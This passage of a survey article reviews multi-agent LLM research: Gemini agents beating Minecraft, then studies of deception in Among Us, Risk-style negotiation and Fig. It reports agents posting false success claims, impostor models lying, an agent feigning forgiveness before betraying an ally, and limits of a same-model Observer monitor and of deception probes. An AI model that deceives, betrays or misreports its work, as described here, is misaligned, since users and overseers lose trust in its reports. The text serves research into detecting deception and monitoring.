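Faldor and colleagues emphasise that they added no Minecraft tools beyond the standard library and its plugin. This is true, but the coding agent is a large scaffold, with instructions and memory designed for long projects. The researchers did not test the team with any of these parts removed, so their results can't show how much the win depended on them.

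### Roles, pearls and blaze powder

Ten minutes after the first program, an agent called janesick proposed a division of labour in the chat. Within another minute, auratian answered with a different plan, and gyldenia replied "Copy that!" The team soon settled into jobs: gyldenia looked for food, beds and flint, bulicame went down to mine diamonds, janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared a portal to the Nether, a dimension of fire and lava.

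The agents worked together on the portal, which took 1 hour and 42 minutes. In a village, auratian found 55 blocks of lava, which players cool with water to make obsidian. Another agent, gyldenia, supplied the flint and buckets. Two seconds after janesick placed the last block of obsidian, auratian lit the frame. By then the team also had iron tools and diamonds.

To reach the dragon's home, the End, the team needed twelve Eyes of Ender. Each one requires an ender pearl and some blaze powder, so the agents split up. In a Nether fortress, janesick found a spawner that produces blazes, the burning creatures that supply the powder. The other three went after pearls, which come from Endermen, creatures nearly three blocks tall that teleport towards any player who looks at them. The agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high, so they could attract an Enderman by looking at it and it couldn't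 fit inside. Five and a half hours into the run, they had 15 pearls in a shared chest.

Human players have used low shelters like these for years, and Gemini's training data probably described them, so the idea is weak evidence of invention. The agents' use of the shelters is better evidence of coordination, because three of them had to work in the same dangerous place and pool what they collected.

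The blaze powder was harder to bring home and took more than six hours. At one point janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions. Later, a Ghast, a floating monster that shoots fireballs, destroyed a pile of dropped items. After that attack, auratian posted a rule for the whole team, and two minutes later janesick added the cause of the loss and a way to prevent it.

### Triangulating the stronghold

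The entrance to the End is in a stronghold, an underground structure that can be more than a kilometre away. A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold. A player can follow the eye and keep throwing, or throw two eyes from different places and work out where their paths would meet. In the eleventh hour of the run, janesick chose the second method.

Its program recorded the eye's position every 50 milliseconds for up to four and a half seconds. From these positions it calculated the direction of flight. Ignoring height, the path of each eye is a line:

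(x, z) = (x₁, z₁) + t₁ · (u₁, v₁)

(x, z) = (x₂, z₂) + t₂ · (u₂, v₂)

The first pair of numbers in each line is the place of the throw, the second is the direction, and t is the distance travelled. At the crossing, both lines have the same x and z, which gives two equations with two unknowns. Solving them for the distance along the first line gives

t₁ = [(z₂ − z₁) · u₂ − (x₂ − x₁) · v₂] / (v₁ · u₂ − u₁ · v₂)

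If the lines are parallel, the denominator is zero, so the program checked for this before dividing. Nearly parallel lines are also a problem, because a tiny error in either line's direction can move the crossing a long way. It therefore helps to throw the eyes from places far apart.

The first eye started at (17.5, −164.5) and flew in the direction (0.3237, −0.9461). The lines crossed about 1,280.4 metres from there:

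x = 17.5 + 1280.4 × 0.3237 ≈ 432

z = −164.5 − 1280.4 × 0.9461 ≈ −1376

The portal room was actually at (463, −1406), so the estimate was off by

√((463 − 432)² + (−1406 + 1376)²) = √(31² + 30²) ≈ 43 metres

This is an error of about 3% of the distance, and the measurement may have been more accurate than that. Minecraft generates its world in square columns 16 blocks wide, and both coordinates of the crossing are multiples of 16. The lines may have met almost exactly at the corner of the column where the game started the stronghold, in which case most of the 43 metres is the distance from that corner to the portal room.

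Minecraft players know this technique well, but janesick still had to turn it into working code, collect usable measurements from a moving object and reuse the first throw in a later calculation. It did all of this alone, but the next step depended on the team.

The agents had to carry the twelve eyes 1.3 kilometres from the village to the stronghold, and auratian drowned while carrying all of them. Items that a dead player drops disappear after a few minutes. Since bulicame was only 8 metres away, janesick and auratian each sent it the exact location and the minute when the eyes would disappear. bulicame recovered all twelve with two and a half minutes left. The team opened the portal 13 hours and 17 minutes after the first program.

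### Fourteen hours in the End

The agents spent more than half of the run trying to kill the dragon, which killed them 69 times. Between attempts, they wrote down that they should never wait on the platform where players arrive and should approach the dragon only when it was perched. They also read the dragon's internal state from the game, including a number for its current phase of behaviour.

Sometimes the dragon got stuck. The agents worked out that if nobody was in the End, the game would unload it, and the dragon would reset when they came back. The quickest way out was to die, because a dead player reappears at its bed in the Overworld. Seventeen and a half hours into the run, all four jumped into the void within six minutes of each other.

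The dragon still kept recovering from its injuries. After about 21 hours of play, auratian worked out that ten crystals on tall obsidian pillars were healing it, and that the team could reach them without a pickaxe. An agent could stand beside a pillar, stack dirt under itself until it reached the top, punch the crystal and dig back down by hand. The team destroyed all ten crystals over the next four hours and forty minutes, with gyldenia destroying six. The dragon died 39 minutes after the last crystal was destroyed. The final blow came from bulicame, which had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

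The delay is surprising, because the healing crystals are among the first things any guide to the fight explains. Gemini's training data almost certainly included such guides, yet nearly eight hours passed between the opening of the portal and auratian's message. Prior knowledge clearly helped the team in many places, but the agents did not always recall it when they needed it, even though there were four of them.

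### The run in numbers

The server log and the saved programs record most of what the agents did. Before the win, they ran 2,783 programs and sent 229 chat messages.

Four agents playing for 27 hours and 14 minutes add up to about 109 agent-hours, so the message rate was

229 / (4 × 27.23) ≈ 2.1 messages per agent-hour

On average, an agent sent a message about every 28 minutes and wrote about twelve programs for every message. White and colleagues had identified communication as the main bottleneck for MineCollab's teams, but this team finished the game with very little chat. The message rate leaves out the shared memory, where the agents kept coordinates and lessons, and doesn't measure whether the messages were useful. A team may send few messages because it coordinates efficiently or because its members mostly work alone.

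The agents died 605 times, or about once every eleven minutes per agent. Monsters caused most of the deaths, but some were deliberate, like the jumps into the void. About 22% of the programs ended in an error. Each character had a program running only about 40% of the time. The rest of the time, the agent was reading results, thinking or writing the next program while the game continued. The same slowness made many teams fail in TickingCollabBench, but it matters far less in Minecraft because a dead character can come back and try again.

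The median player takes 45 hours to finish Minecraft's main story, according to HowLongToBeat figures that Faldor and colleagues cite. The four agents finished in less time than that, but their combined playing time was more than twice as long. The human speedrun record for a random world is under seven minutes.

The four players made roughly 24,000 calls to the model, which processed 1.35 billion tokens of input and generated 16 million tokens of output. This comes to about $520 at Gemini 4 Argon's introductory list price and $1,040 at the standard price. The input cost less because 91% of it was cached text that the model had already processed.

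In the Gizmodo article *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon*, Hawking (2026) makes fun of the deaths but finds the teamwork interesting. Hawking treats the run as more of a coding achievement than a gaming one, which seems right given how the agents played, and also as a prelude to the automation of more jobs. Faldor and colleagues write that complex software projects require the same long-term coding and coordination. The run supports this comparison only in part. Software engineers do have to keep a plan together and learn from errors, but few employers could tolerate hundreds of serious failures on the way to one success. In Minecraft, most of those failures meant losing a few minutes and some equipment.

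### How much of the teamwork was emergent?

Leong (2026), in *Google's Gemini AI Agents Beat Minecraft After 27 Hours*, wrote that the agents "spontaneously developed a division of labor". Their instructions had told them to decide how to share the work, so some division was to be expected. But nobody told janesick to make tools or auratian to build the portal, so these roles were emergent by the definition used for the other cases.

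The agents' roles were also fairly loose. Faldor and colleagues report that each agent settled into a role, but their descriptions of the roles are mostly lists of what each agent achieved at different stages. The agent that gathered food at the start, for example, destroyed most of the crystals at the end. Project Sid checked whether its villagers kept the same occupations over time, and whether that pattern disappeared when a module was removed. No similar test exists for the Gemini team. Its agents moved from job to job rather than specialising, which may well have been the better strategy because the work changed so much.

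The note-taking was seeded, but at least one shared lesson changed how the whole team worked. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the team about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function and explained how to avoid it. All four agents later wrote programs containing a helper function with the fix, 655 programs in total. This is some of the best evidence of coordination in the run, because the effect of one agent's discovery on the other three can be seen in the log.

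The tools were also partly seeded. The agents were instructed to build reusable tools, but they chose which ones. They kept 146 pieces of code and data available between programs, including 42 helper functions. One piece ran in the background and kept a character afloat in water while its agent was thinking. Another was a counter that made leftover code stop after a program had timed out, and 1,519 programs referred to it. With these tools, the agents partly solved the delay between planning and acting, a problem that other researchers had solved in the scaffold.

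The instructions did not tell the agents to rescue or warn each other. Faldor and colleagues counted such messages by searching the chat for simple text patterns, and a single message could count towards several behaviours. The counts therefore measure how often the agents talked about helping, not how often they helped. The recovery of the twelve eyes is more convincing because the log contains the death, both messages and the result.

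### False reports and the Observer

A team that relies on chat is vulnerable to false messages. In Project Sid, an agent could promise a pickaxe while another of its modules sent it off exploring. The Gemini agents also sent false messages, but for a different reason, which was that their programs could post to chat automatically. One of auratian's programs announced a success that hadn't happened because it didn't first check that the action had worked. Two minutes later, auratian corrected the message, explaining that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch".

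In the other published case, janesick burned to death and one second later reported that it was returning with twelve portions of blaze powder. Its teammate gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. The instruction to report honestly can explain why auratian corrected itself, but it less obviously explains why gyldenia compared a teammate's claim with the record of deaths. Two examples can't show how reliable such checks were, and Faldor and colleagues do not estimate how many false messages went uncorrected.

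A fifth agent, the Observer, watched the run without ever entering the game. Its instructions were to check the players' claims against the record before repeating them, and to report fabricated results and specification gaming, which means meeting a goal as literally stated by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring. It could intervene if the environment failed, for example because a tool broke, but not to improve the players' strategy. It published a live report with a progress summary, a log of verified events and notes on technical problems. It found no specification gaming.

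Faldor and colleagues call the Observer an independent witness, and it did have a separate job and nothing to gain from killing the dragon. But it was another copy of the same coding agent, running on the same Gemini 4 Argon model. If the model tends to overlook some kinds of cheating, or to treat them as acceptable, the players and the Observer are likely to share that tendency. The researchers did not report planting a false claim or an exploit to see whether the Observer would catch it, so its clean report is hard to interpret. They did review a sample of the logs by hand and found no cheating.

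The evidence for the win doesn't depend on the Observer. The Minecraft server recorded that bulicame had earned "Free the End", the achievement for killing the dragon. The researchers also kept every program with its output, and none of the programs used a server command, the most obvious way to cheat.

### Was it fair play?

Two of the team's methods might look like cheating. The agents read information about the dragon that the game never displays, and they died on purpose to reset the dragon. The instructions allowed any means within the rules of survival mode but prohibited exploiting flaws in the environment or its evaluation.

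Reading the dragon's state was within both. The researchers had provided Mineflayer, which was the agents' only view of the game. A person can also see the dragon's health on a bar at the top of the screen and watch it land, so the phase number mainly made the timing more exact. Access to that number does weaken any comparison with human players, who would probably have to do without such information in a competition. Faldor and colleagues list this among the limits of the result.

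Jumping into the void was also legal. Survival mode lets players die and return to their beds, and people use the same shortcut to leave the End. The reset is more questionable, because it relied on how the software unloads an empty dimension. But the agents used it to fix a dragon that was stuck because of another quirk of the game, and they still had to destroy the crystals and kill it afterwards. It would have been specification gaming if they had got credit without really killing the dragon, for instance by triggering the achievement with a command.

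The goal set no penalty for dying, which made deliberate death attractive. A team that had to keep its characters alive would have needed a different plan for the End and, judging by the other 600 or so deaths, would have failed long before getting there. The Easy setting also helped, because monsters do less damage than on Normal or Hard and hunger can't kill a player.

The agents could have looked up how to win, since they had web search and the rules did not clearly forbid using it. None of their Minecraft programs made a network request, and neither their chat nor the Observer's report mentions a web source. This is only indirect evidence that they didn't, because an agent would normally search from its own machine, not from inside the game. Searching would probably have made little difference, because the model already knew so much about Minecraft.

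The run also did not test whether the agents could see, because they read only text. Leong credited them with "multimodal reasoning", but that term usually means working with images as well as text. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who studies AI in games, called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode", according to NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He was talking about SIMA 2, another Google DeepMind agent, which plays many games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. Faldor and colleagues agree that playing this way is much harder than what their team did.

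### Would one agent have been enough?

The paper describes the researchers' first launch, so they did not pick the best of many attempts. But a single success is weak evidence of reliability, because a team that wins only one game in five could still win its first. The random world may also have been lucky, with lava in a village near the start. On the other hand, six server restarts interrupted the game, so conditions were not ideal.

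Faldor and colleagues did not test a Gemini agent working alone on the same task, either with the same budget or a different one. The nearest comparison comes from a community project called AI Bengineering. On 15 September 2026, about a month before Google DeepMind published its result, one agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 killed the dragon alone. It played on Normal difficulty, where monsters do more damage, but it had 37 high-level Minecraft tools, while the Gemini agents had to write their own programs. In another project from the same autumn, a developer named Malde combined a planner with a second model that selected actions. That system won on Peaceful, a setting that removes most monsters, in a fixed world chosen for fast play.

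These runs explain why Google DeepMind worded its claim to be first so carefully. It covers only agents that used just the standard Mineflayer library, without tools written for the game or a world scouted in advance. The line under the headline of Hawking's article quotes only the beginning of the claim, about the first autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents, which is doubtful without those conditions.

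The Claude run also shows that killing the dragon doesn't require a team, but it can't show whether the team helped, because the model, tools and difficulty all differed. The missing experiment would give one Gemini agent the same library and about $520 of computing, and repeat both the solo and team versions in several random worlds. A third version, with four agents that could neither chat nor share notes, would separate the benefit of communication from the benefit of having more characters. At these prices, ten runs of each version would cost around $15,000.

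In another test from September 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours. *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, an article in Tom's Hardware, reports that Astra got further than any previous model had in that test. Astra then put its most valuable items in a chest, and a Creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed both the chest and the bed where Astra would have respawned. After that, Astra spent several hours growing potatoes. The farming isn't evidence that Astra was "apparently sad and defeated", as Tom's Hardware described it, because it could equally mean that the model had no good plan for starting again.

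A team is somewhat protected from this kind of accident, since a single explosion is less likely to ruin four characters than one. The Gemini agents constantly lost equipment but kept going, partly because they recovered one another's belongings. They could also look for food, iron and diamonds at the same time. But they kept their pearls in one chest, so a single Creeper could have set them back hours too.

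Being a team was sometimes a handicap in the End. In the run's most striking example of coordination, four agents agreed to die within six minutes by jumping into the void so that the dragon would reset. They had to do it together because the game unloads the End only when nobody is left there. An agent playing alone could have reset the dragon by leaving.

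## Agents playing against each other: Among Us and rival Minecraft teams

The four Gemini agents shared one goal, so they had no reason to mislead each other. The false messages they sent came from careless code. To study deliberate deception, researchers need players whose interests conflict. Many use Among Us, a video game about a spaceship crew with a few hidden killers. Others have set teams against each other in Minecraft or let players form alliances they can break.

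### Among Us as a text game

*AMONGAGENTS* (Chi, Mao and Tang, 2024) presents a text version of Among Us for language models. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), a paper named after the game, extends this version to study deception. Seven agents move between 14 rooms. Five are crewmates, who must complete tasks such as repairing wiring, and two are impostors, who must kill crewmates without getting caught. Only the impostors know each agent's role.

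At every step, the scaffold shows an agent where it is, who is in the room and what it can do next. The model replies with a summary of events, a private plan and one action. A crewmate can move, complete a task, check the security cameras or report a body. An impostor can also pretend to do a task, kill a crewmate in the same room or crawl through a vent to another room.

A meeting starts when a player reports a body or makes an emergency call. The surviving players talk for three rounds and then vote, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. The crewmates win by finishing all their tasks or voting out both impostors. The impostors win if their number equals the crewmates', or if 50 steps pass without a crewmate victory.

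### From role assignment to vote

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso published a step from one impostor's game of Among Us. The prompt told an agent called white that it was an impostor and green was its partner. Red and pink walked to the Upper Engine, and lime went to Weapons. White walked to Medbay and took a vent to Electrical. It noted that its pretend task in Security would serve as an alibi, then took another vent there, hoping to find a crewmate alone.

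This invented continuation adds two crewmates, blue and yellow. Lime walks into Security to look at the cameras. White kills lime and escapes through the vent to Medbay. A few steps later, pink finds the body and reports it, and the six survivors meet.

White now has several ways to mislead them. It can claim that it was in Medbay the whole time, which is falsification. It can mention that it finished its tasks quickly and leave out the kill, which is concealment. Or it can say that it was somewhere nearby but didn't really see what happened, which is equivocation. White chooses the vague answer and suggests that everyone look more closely at red. Red replies that pink was with it most of the time, and pink agrees.

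Pink, red and blue vote for white, white and green vote for red, and yellow abstains. White is ejected by three votes to two, leaving green as the only impostor against four crewmates. If blue and yellow had believed white, the crew would have ejected red. Two impostors would then have faced three crewmates, and one more kill would have won them the game.

### Ratings for deceiving and detecting

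Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with random line-ups drawn from 18 models that were popular in April 2025. They gave every model two ratings based on Elo, the system that chess players use. Deception Elo depends on its results as an impostor and Detection Elo on its results as a crewmate. An impostor with rating Rᵢ, playing against crewmates with an average rating of R_c, has an expected chance of winning of

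E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − Rᵢ)/400))

After the game, its new rating is

Rᵢ + 32 · (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1,600 against crewmates who average 1,500 has an expected chance of 64%. It gains 11.5 points if it wins and loses 20.5 if it doesn't.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher Deception Elo than the other models. Smaller models without reasoning training detected deception about as well as the reasoning models did. The researchers concluded that progress in AI was improving deception more than detection. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports that deceiving was also easier than detecting in Werewolf, a similar party game. The werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns, while the other players' judgements were right only about 52% of the time.

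Deception Elo is based only on who won, but an impostor can win because its partner did the killing, or by staying out of sight until the 50 steps run out. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore measured deception more directly. In more than 8,700 games with 21 models, Mirakhor paused each meeting at fixed points and asked the agents what they believed about one another, to check whether an impostor had changed anyone's mind.

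The crewmates' ratings correlated strongly with their ability to identify impostors (0.81). The impostors' ratings correlated only weakly with their ability to deceive (0.22) and more strongly with their survival (0.47). Among the open models, larger ones were better at detecting impostors but no better at deceiving, which is the opposite of the trend in the 2025 study.

Differences in the scaffolds may explain part of this disagreement. Mirakhor gave agents a structured memory and a debate in stages. Removing the stages lowered the crewmates' accuracy in choosing whom to eject by 21.6 percentage points. But the low correlation is a serious problem for Deception Elo. The 2025 ratings show that reasoning models won more often as impostors, but not that they were better at making others believe something false.

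### Reading deception from inside the model

A crew of language models has to judge a player by its words and movements, but researchers can also look at the numbers inside the model. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso did this with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers. They took the 5,120 numbers that represent each unit of text halfway through Microsoft's Phi-4 model, and calculated

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

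where h is the list of numbers, and w and b are weights that the probe learns from examples. The result, p, is the estimated probability that the text is deceptive.

The researchers trained probes on material from outside the game, such as answers from a model told to pretend to be honest or dishonest, then applied them to Among Us. A probe's AUROC is the chance that it gives a random deceptive example a higher score than a random honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception, which also includes actions and true statements meant to mislead.

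These probes failed on a set of true and false answers to trivia questions. The researchers suggest that the probes respond to an intention to deceive, which a model lacks when it simply reads a false answer. When Phi-4 had to continue a false answer, it often steered back towards the truth.

Another explanation is that the probes recognise the impostor role rather than deception. Impostors are told their role in their prompts, and they did almost all the deceiving in this data. The probes also reacted to harmless uses of words like "suspicion". *Telling FIBS* (2026) separates lying from being an impostor by sorting statements from the game by both role and truthfulness. A probe that only recognises impostors would wrongly flag their true statements and miss the crewmates' lies. Because crewmates rarely lie, all 1,616 of their lies came from having the models replay situations with an added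 instruction to state a particular falsehood. This test is fairer, although a lie told on instruction may look different inside a model from one the model chose to tell.

Detecting deception was easier than preventing it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label. A feature related to promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967. But when they adjusted such features in Llama 3.3 70B, small changes made no difference and large ones made the impostors incoherent rather than honest.

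### What impostors say

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studies the language of deception in 1,100 games, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crew size and number of impostors. Each game had four to eight players. Llama 3.2, an older Meta model, played every role. Google's Gemini then sorted almost 35,000 statements by purpose and by type of deception.

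About 98% of the statements were directives, such as a suggestion to check Electrical next. Impostors made slightly more factual claims, including denials and explanations, than crewmates (1.7% against 0.5%). Of the statements labelled deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, 2.2% were falsification, such as a false alibi, and 0.7% were concealment. Gemini could not classify the rest.

Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections, with a correlation of 0.56. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to social pressure. The correlation may also reflect the amount of talk, since games with more ejections have more meetings. None of the three types of deception predicted which side won. The amount the agents talked was also barely related to the outcome, but crews did better when their discussions led to ejections.

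The labels are open to doubt. Two people who labelled 50 statements agreed on 73% of them, and Gemini agreed with the human labels 86% of the time. That agreement is reasonable for judging wording, but vague wording is weak evidence of deceit. Gemini also found equivocation among the crewmates, who had much less to hide, so Llama 3.2 may have been vague in either role. Concealment is especially hard to count because a judge needs to know what the speaker left out. The study used only one model, so it can't show whether stronger models are equally evasive.

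*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) recreates Among Us in Minecraft to include deception through movement. Eight agents see the world as images and act through Mineflayer. An impostor can stalk a victim, wait until nobody is watching, run from the body or pretend to be busy at a workstation. The paper identifies 11 kinds of non-verbal deception and 12 verbal ones. Imitating ordinary crewmates distinguished successful models from unsuccessful ones better than anything they said, although some models won mainly through verbal lies.

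Ahn and colleagues also held the model fixed and varied its scaffold in 192 matches. Changes to memory, planning, reflection or the prompt shifted how often impostors won, so a model's rating in this game depends partly on its scaffold. One version of the prompt taught deceptive tactics with worked examples, and another gave only the rules and the role. In an earlier test, impostors that relied on their own view, without a map of the other players' last known positions, made no kills in ten games.

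Models that did well as impostors also tended to do well as crewmates. But when each model played against copies of itself, Mirakhor found a correlation of −0.62 between detecting impostors and doing well as one. The two results are compatible, because a model that is good at finding impostors makes it harder for copies of itself to win as impostors.

### When the rules ask for lies

A model that lies well as an impostor in Among Us may only be playing the game well, so its lies need not reveal any inclination to deceive. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the game "requires deception to win", but they argue that the behaviour is still open-ended because the prompt explains the rules and the objective without giving examples of lies or telling the model to lie. In their conference slides, they contrast this with tests that force a model into a dishonest persona.

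In Among Us, the impostor's prompt includes the mission of eliminating crewmates, a list of options that includes fake tasks, and a warning to choose its words carefully because everyone will vote. The aim of deceiving therefore comes from the prompt, though the particular alibis are emergent. The models' training data probably also included text about Among Us.

A model's skill at deception matters whether or not it is inclined to deceive. A model that can keep up a false story for a whole game could do the same for a user whose goal required it. The crewmates' results matter too, because some proposals for controlling AI depend on one model noticing when another is misbehaving. A probe that detects lies told in a game is also useful, provided it works on lies told for other reasons.

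Deception is evidence of a disposition to deceive only if the rules do not call for it. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) comes closer to providing such evidence, with a system that modifies existing text games or invents new ones to create opportunities for a particular behaviour. The player's instructions state the relevant norm, so breaking it differs from ordinary good play. In one example, a player must not reveal a secret to its partner, but the partner interprets an exclamation mark as a code.

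Five models told to play to win attempted deception in 54.8% of the episodes designed to elicit it, and betrayal in 49.7% of the episodes designed to elicit betrayal. These rates apply to games that tempt the models to misbehave, because the system discards scenarios in which normal play would win. The researchers also compared some of the scenarios with matched control games. The changes made to create temptation raised the rate of attempts by 10.9%, averaged over six behaviours including cooperation. Much of the behaviour therefore occurred without those changes, though some of the original games already rewarded deception.

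The discarded scenarios might be the most informative about whether a model has a disposition to lie. If it lies when honesty would win just as easily, wanting a higher score doesn't explain the lie. Researchers could also question an impostor after the game has ended. If it kept to its alibi with nothing left to win, its role would no longer be a good explanation for the lie.

Another option is to compare models under identical rules. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 standard games from game theory. The models behaved similarly when they had to compete or coordinate, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, a difference too large for the rules to explain. Cooperation also changed between generations, falling from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations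 of OpenAI's models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's, so a disposition measured this way applies only to the version tested.

### Rival teams in PillagerBench

Minecraft contests are less suited to studying lies, but they show whether a team can adapt to an opponent. *PillagerBench* (2025) has two contests, each between two teams of two agents. Each episode lasts two minutes, and the teams can sabotage each other.

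In Mushroom War, a team scores by harvesting mushrooms in its own area. The mushrooms grow back only while seven or fewer of the area's 12 slime blocks remain. The slime keeps returning, so a sensible team has one agent clear it while the other harvests. A team can also destroy its rival's mushrooms or put slime in the rival's area, but this takes time away from harvesting.

In Dash & Dine, a more complicated game, the teams share small farms, cook food and hand it in for points, with more filling dishes worth more. Each team can score with only three kinds of food, so it has to commit early. A rival can ruin a team's plan by digging up the crop it depends on.

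The researchers built a system called TactiCrafter for these contests. Its tactics module writes a plan of up to six lines that gives each agent a job. Each character has its own model, which turns the plan into code, and a critic, which checks whether the agent has kept to it. After an episode, two other modules update what the team knows:

- The causal model lists what each action needs and what it produces. For example, making bread needs wheat and produces bread.
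- The opponent model reads the rival team's chat and guesses its tactics. This is easier than it sounds, because the software automatically announces many of the agents' actions in a chat that both teams can read.

The tactics module then uses both to revise the plan. In the main test, TactiCrafter ran on GPT-4o and played five scripted opponents in each contest, including one that did nothing. The researchers compared it with random actions and with a central planner, a single GPT-4o prompt that wrote the code for both agents once per episode. A draw counted as half a win.

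| System | Average points | Average lead | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1.33 | −13.66 | 15% |
| Single prompt | 11.33 | −2.88 | 42% |
| TactiCrafter | 13.05 | −1.16 | 46% |

TactiCrafter did best, but it still lost to the scripts more often than it won. If it always beat the opponent that did nothing, it won only about a third of its other games. Its win rate was also only four percentage points higher than the single prompt's. Each system played about 150 episodes, so the difference is about six wins, which could easily be luck.

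The benefit of the extra modules is equally uncertain. The team won 45% of its games without the opponent model, and its average lead was larger without the causal model than with the complete system. Speed may have mattered more. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, took about 25 seconds per response in a two-minute game and won only 36% of the time.

To test adaptation, the researchers had TactiCrafter play five episodes against one opponent, then a sixth against either the same opponent or a different one. In the sixth episode, it led by an average of 1.53 points and won 47% of the time against the same opponent, but trailed by an average of 2.84 points and won 38% of the time against a different one. The difference came from Dash & Dine, since the win rate in Mushroom War was 33% in both cases. Only about 30 episodes were against familiar opponents, so the difference in points is more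 convincing than the difference in win rate.

Practising against a copy of itself improved TactiCrafter's results in one game and worsened them in another. In Mushroom War, 15 episodes of self-play reduced the team's average deficit against the scripted opponents from 8 points to 1.8. In Dash & Dine, 20 episodes turned a lead of 3 points into a deficit of 5.2. The researchers think TactiCrafter had become too specialised in beating its own strategies, the same problem that Melting Pot had exposed in reinforcement-learning agents.

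Some losses had little to do with strategy. In one Dash & Dine episode, an agent called Blink looked for sweet berries in its own inventory instead of on the bushes. It concluded that there were none and harvested potatoes without replanting them. Its teammate did the same, and they destroyed their own crop.

### Alliances in Cooperate to Compete

Teams are fixed by the rules in Among Us and PillagerBench, but players choose their own allies in *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The game is based on Risk, a board game about conquering territory with armies. Four players compete for 12 territories, most of them grouped into four regions. Each player has a secret objective to control two regions at opposite corners, and can see only their own territories and those next to them.

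Once per turn, a player can start a private negotiation of up to eight messages. The players might agree not to attack each other, share information or fight a common enemy. They can also make a sacrifice to show goodwill by placing troops on another player's territory. Nothing enforces an agreement, and only one player can win. Cicero faced similar choices in Diplomacy, but O'Neill and colleagues simplified the board so that success would depend more on negotiation.

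In one game, the agent playing yellow hid from blue that their objectives conflicted. It formed alliances with blue and green, then persuaded blue to attack green. When blue broke their agreement, yellow pretended to forgive it and accepted its support. On turn 17, yellow turned on blue and won.

To compare people with models, the researchers had 40 participants play 82 games, each against three agents. They then ran games from the same starting positions with a mixture of six models, and again with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the human player's place.

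| | People | Mixed models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Promises of troops made per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Opponents approached per game | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with deception | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

The agents allied with almost anyone who asked. People were more selective and gave away much less, and they were promised troops in about a third of their deals. They also approached more opponents than the mixed models did. O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable than the agents. This holds for the comparison with Gemini, but the difference from the mixed models could be due to chance (p = 0.43).

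Gemini deceived more often than the mixed models but also kept more of its agreements. A player can do both by honouring a truce while hiding its objective. GPT-5.2 identified deception by reading the agents' private reasons for their messages, so the researchers have no deception rate for human players. These figures are better evidence of the models' dispositions than those from Among Us, because an honest player can win this game. However, the rules made clear that agreements were not binding, and the command for starting a conversation was called "collude".

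The researchers then changed one agent's instructions at a time to find out what helped it win. The mixed models won 22.2% of games from a larger set of 162 starting positions. An agent that could not negotiate won 12.3%, so alliances mattered. An agent that stuck to one partner won 16.7%, but the drop from 22.2% was not statistically significant.

Instructing the agent to press for better deals raised its win rate to 30.9%, as did instructing it to ask for more troops. Instructing it to deceive when necessary raised the rate to 32.7%. With that instruction, the agent deceived someone in 83% of its negotiations, up from 21%, and kept 62.2% of its agreements, down from 70.6%. Each of the three improvements needs repeating because the researchers tested five instructions and the p-values were between 0.017 and 0.041.

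It is also unclear how much of the last improvement came from lying. The deceptive agent also approached more opponents and accepted fewer first offers, as the successful human players did. Its opponents agreed to nearly every deal and had no special instruction to be suspicious. Deception could help much less if all the players had received the same advice.

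## Five towns run by different models: Emergence World

Emergence World, a simulated town from 2026, has no winner and no task to finish, so the models have more freedom in how they behave than in Among Us, where the game requires impostors to lie. Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI, an American company that builds AI agents for businesses, started five copies of the town with the same ten characters and the same rules. Four copies each ran on a different model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of all four. After 15 days, two towns still had all ten residents, two had none, and the mixed town had three.

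### Ten residents and their needs

The town has more than 40 places, including a library, a police station, a town hall and the residents' homes. Its clock and weather follow New York's, and residents can read live news and search the internet. Each resident has a role. Lovely, the community anchor, organises events and preserves the town's history. Kade, the risk researcher, gambles its resources. Anchor is the conflict mediator, but the instructions in its profile are to create disagreements rather than settle them.

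On each turn, the scaffold gives the model a description of the resident's personality, surroundings and needs, and the model responds by calling one of more than 120 tools. About 30 are always available, for tasks such as walking, sending messages and planning. About 40 more appear when they seem relevant to the resident's recent reasoning. The rest depend on the situation, so a resident can do research only at the library and vote only at the town hall.

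Each agent has three kinds of memory. The software keeps a dated record of events and conversations, which the agent can search. The agent also writes a diary that sums up what has happened to it. A separate file lists the other agents it knows, with a relationship label and a level of trust for each.

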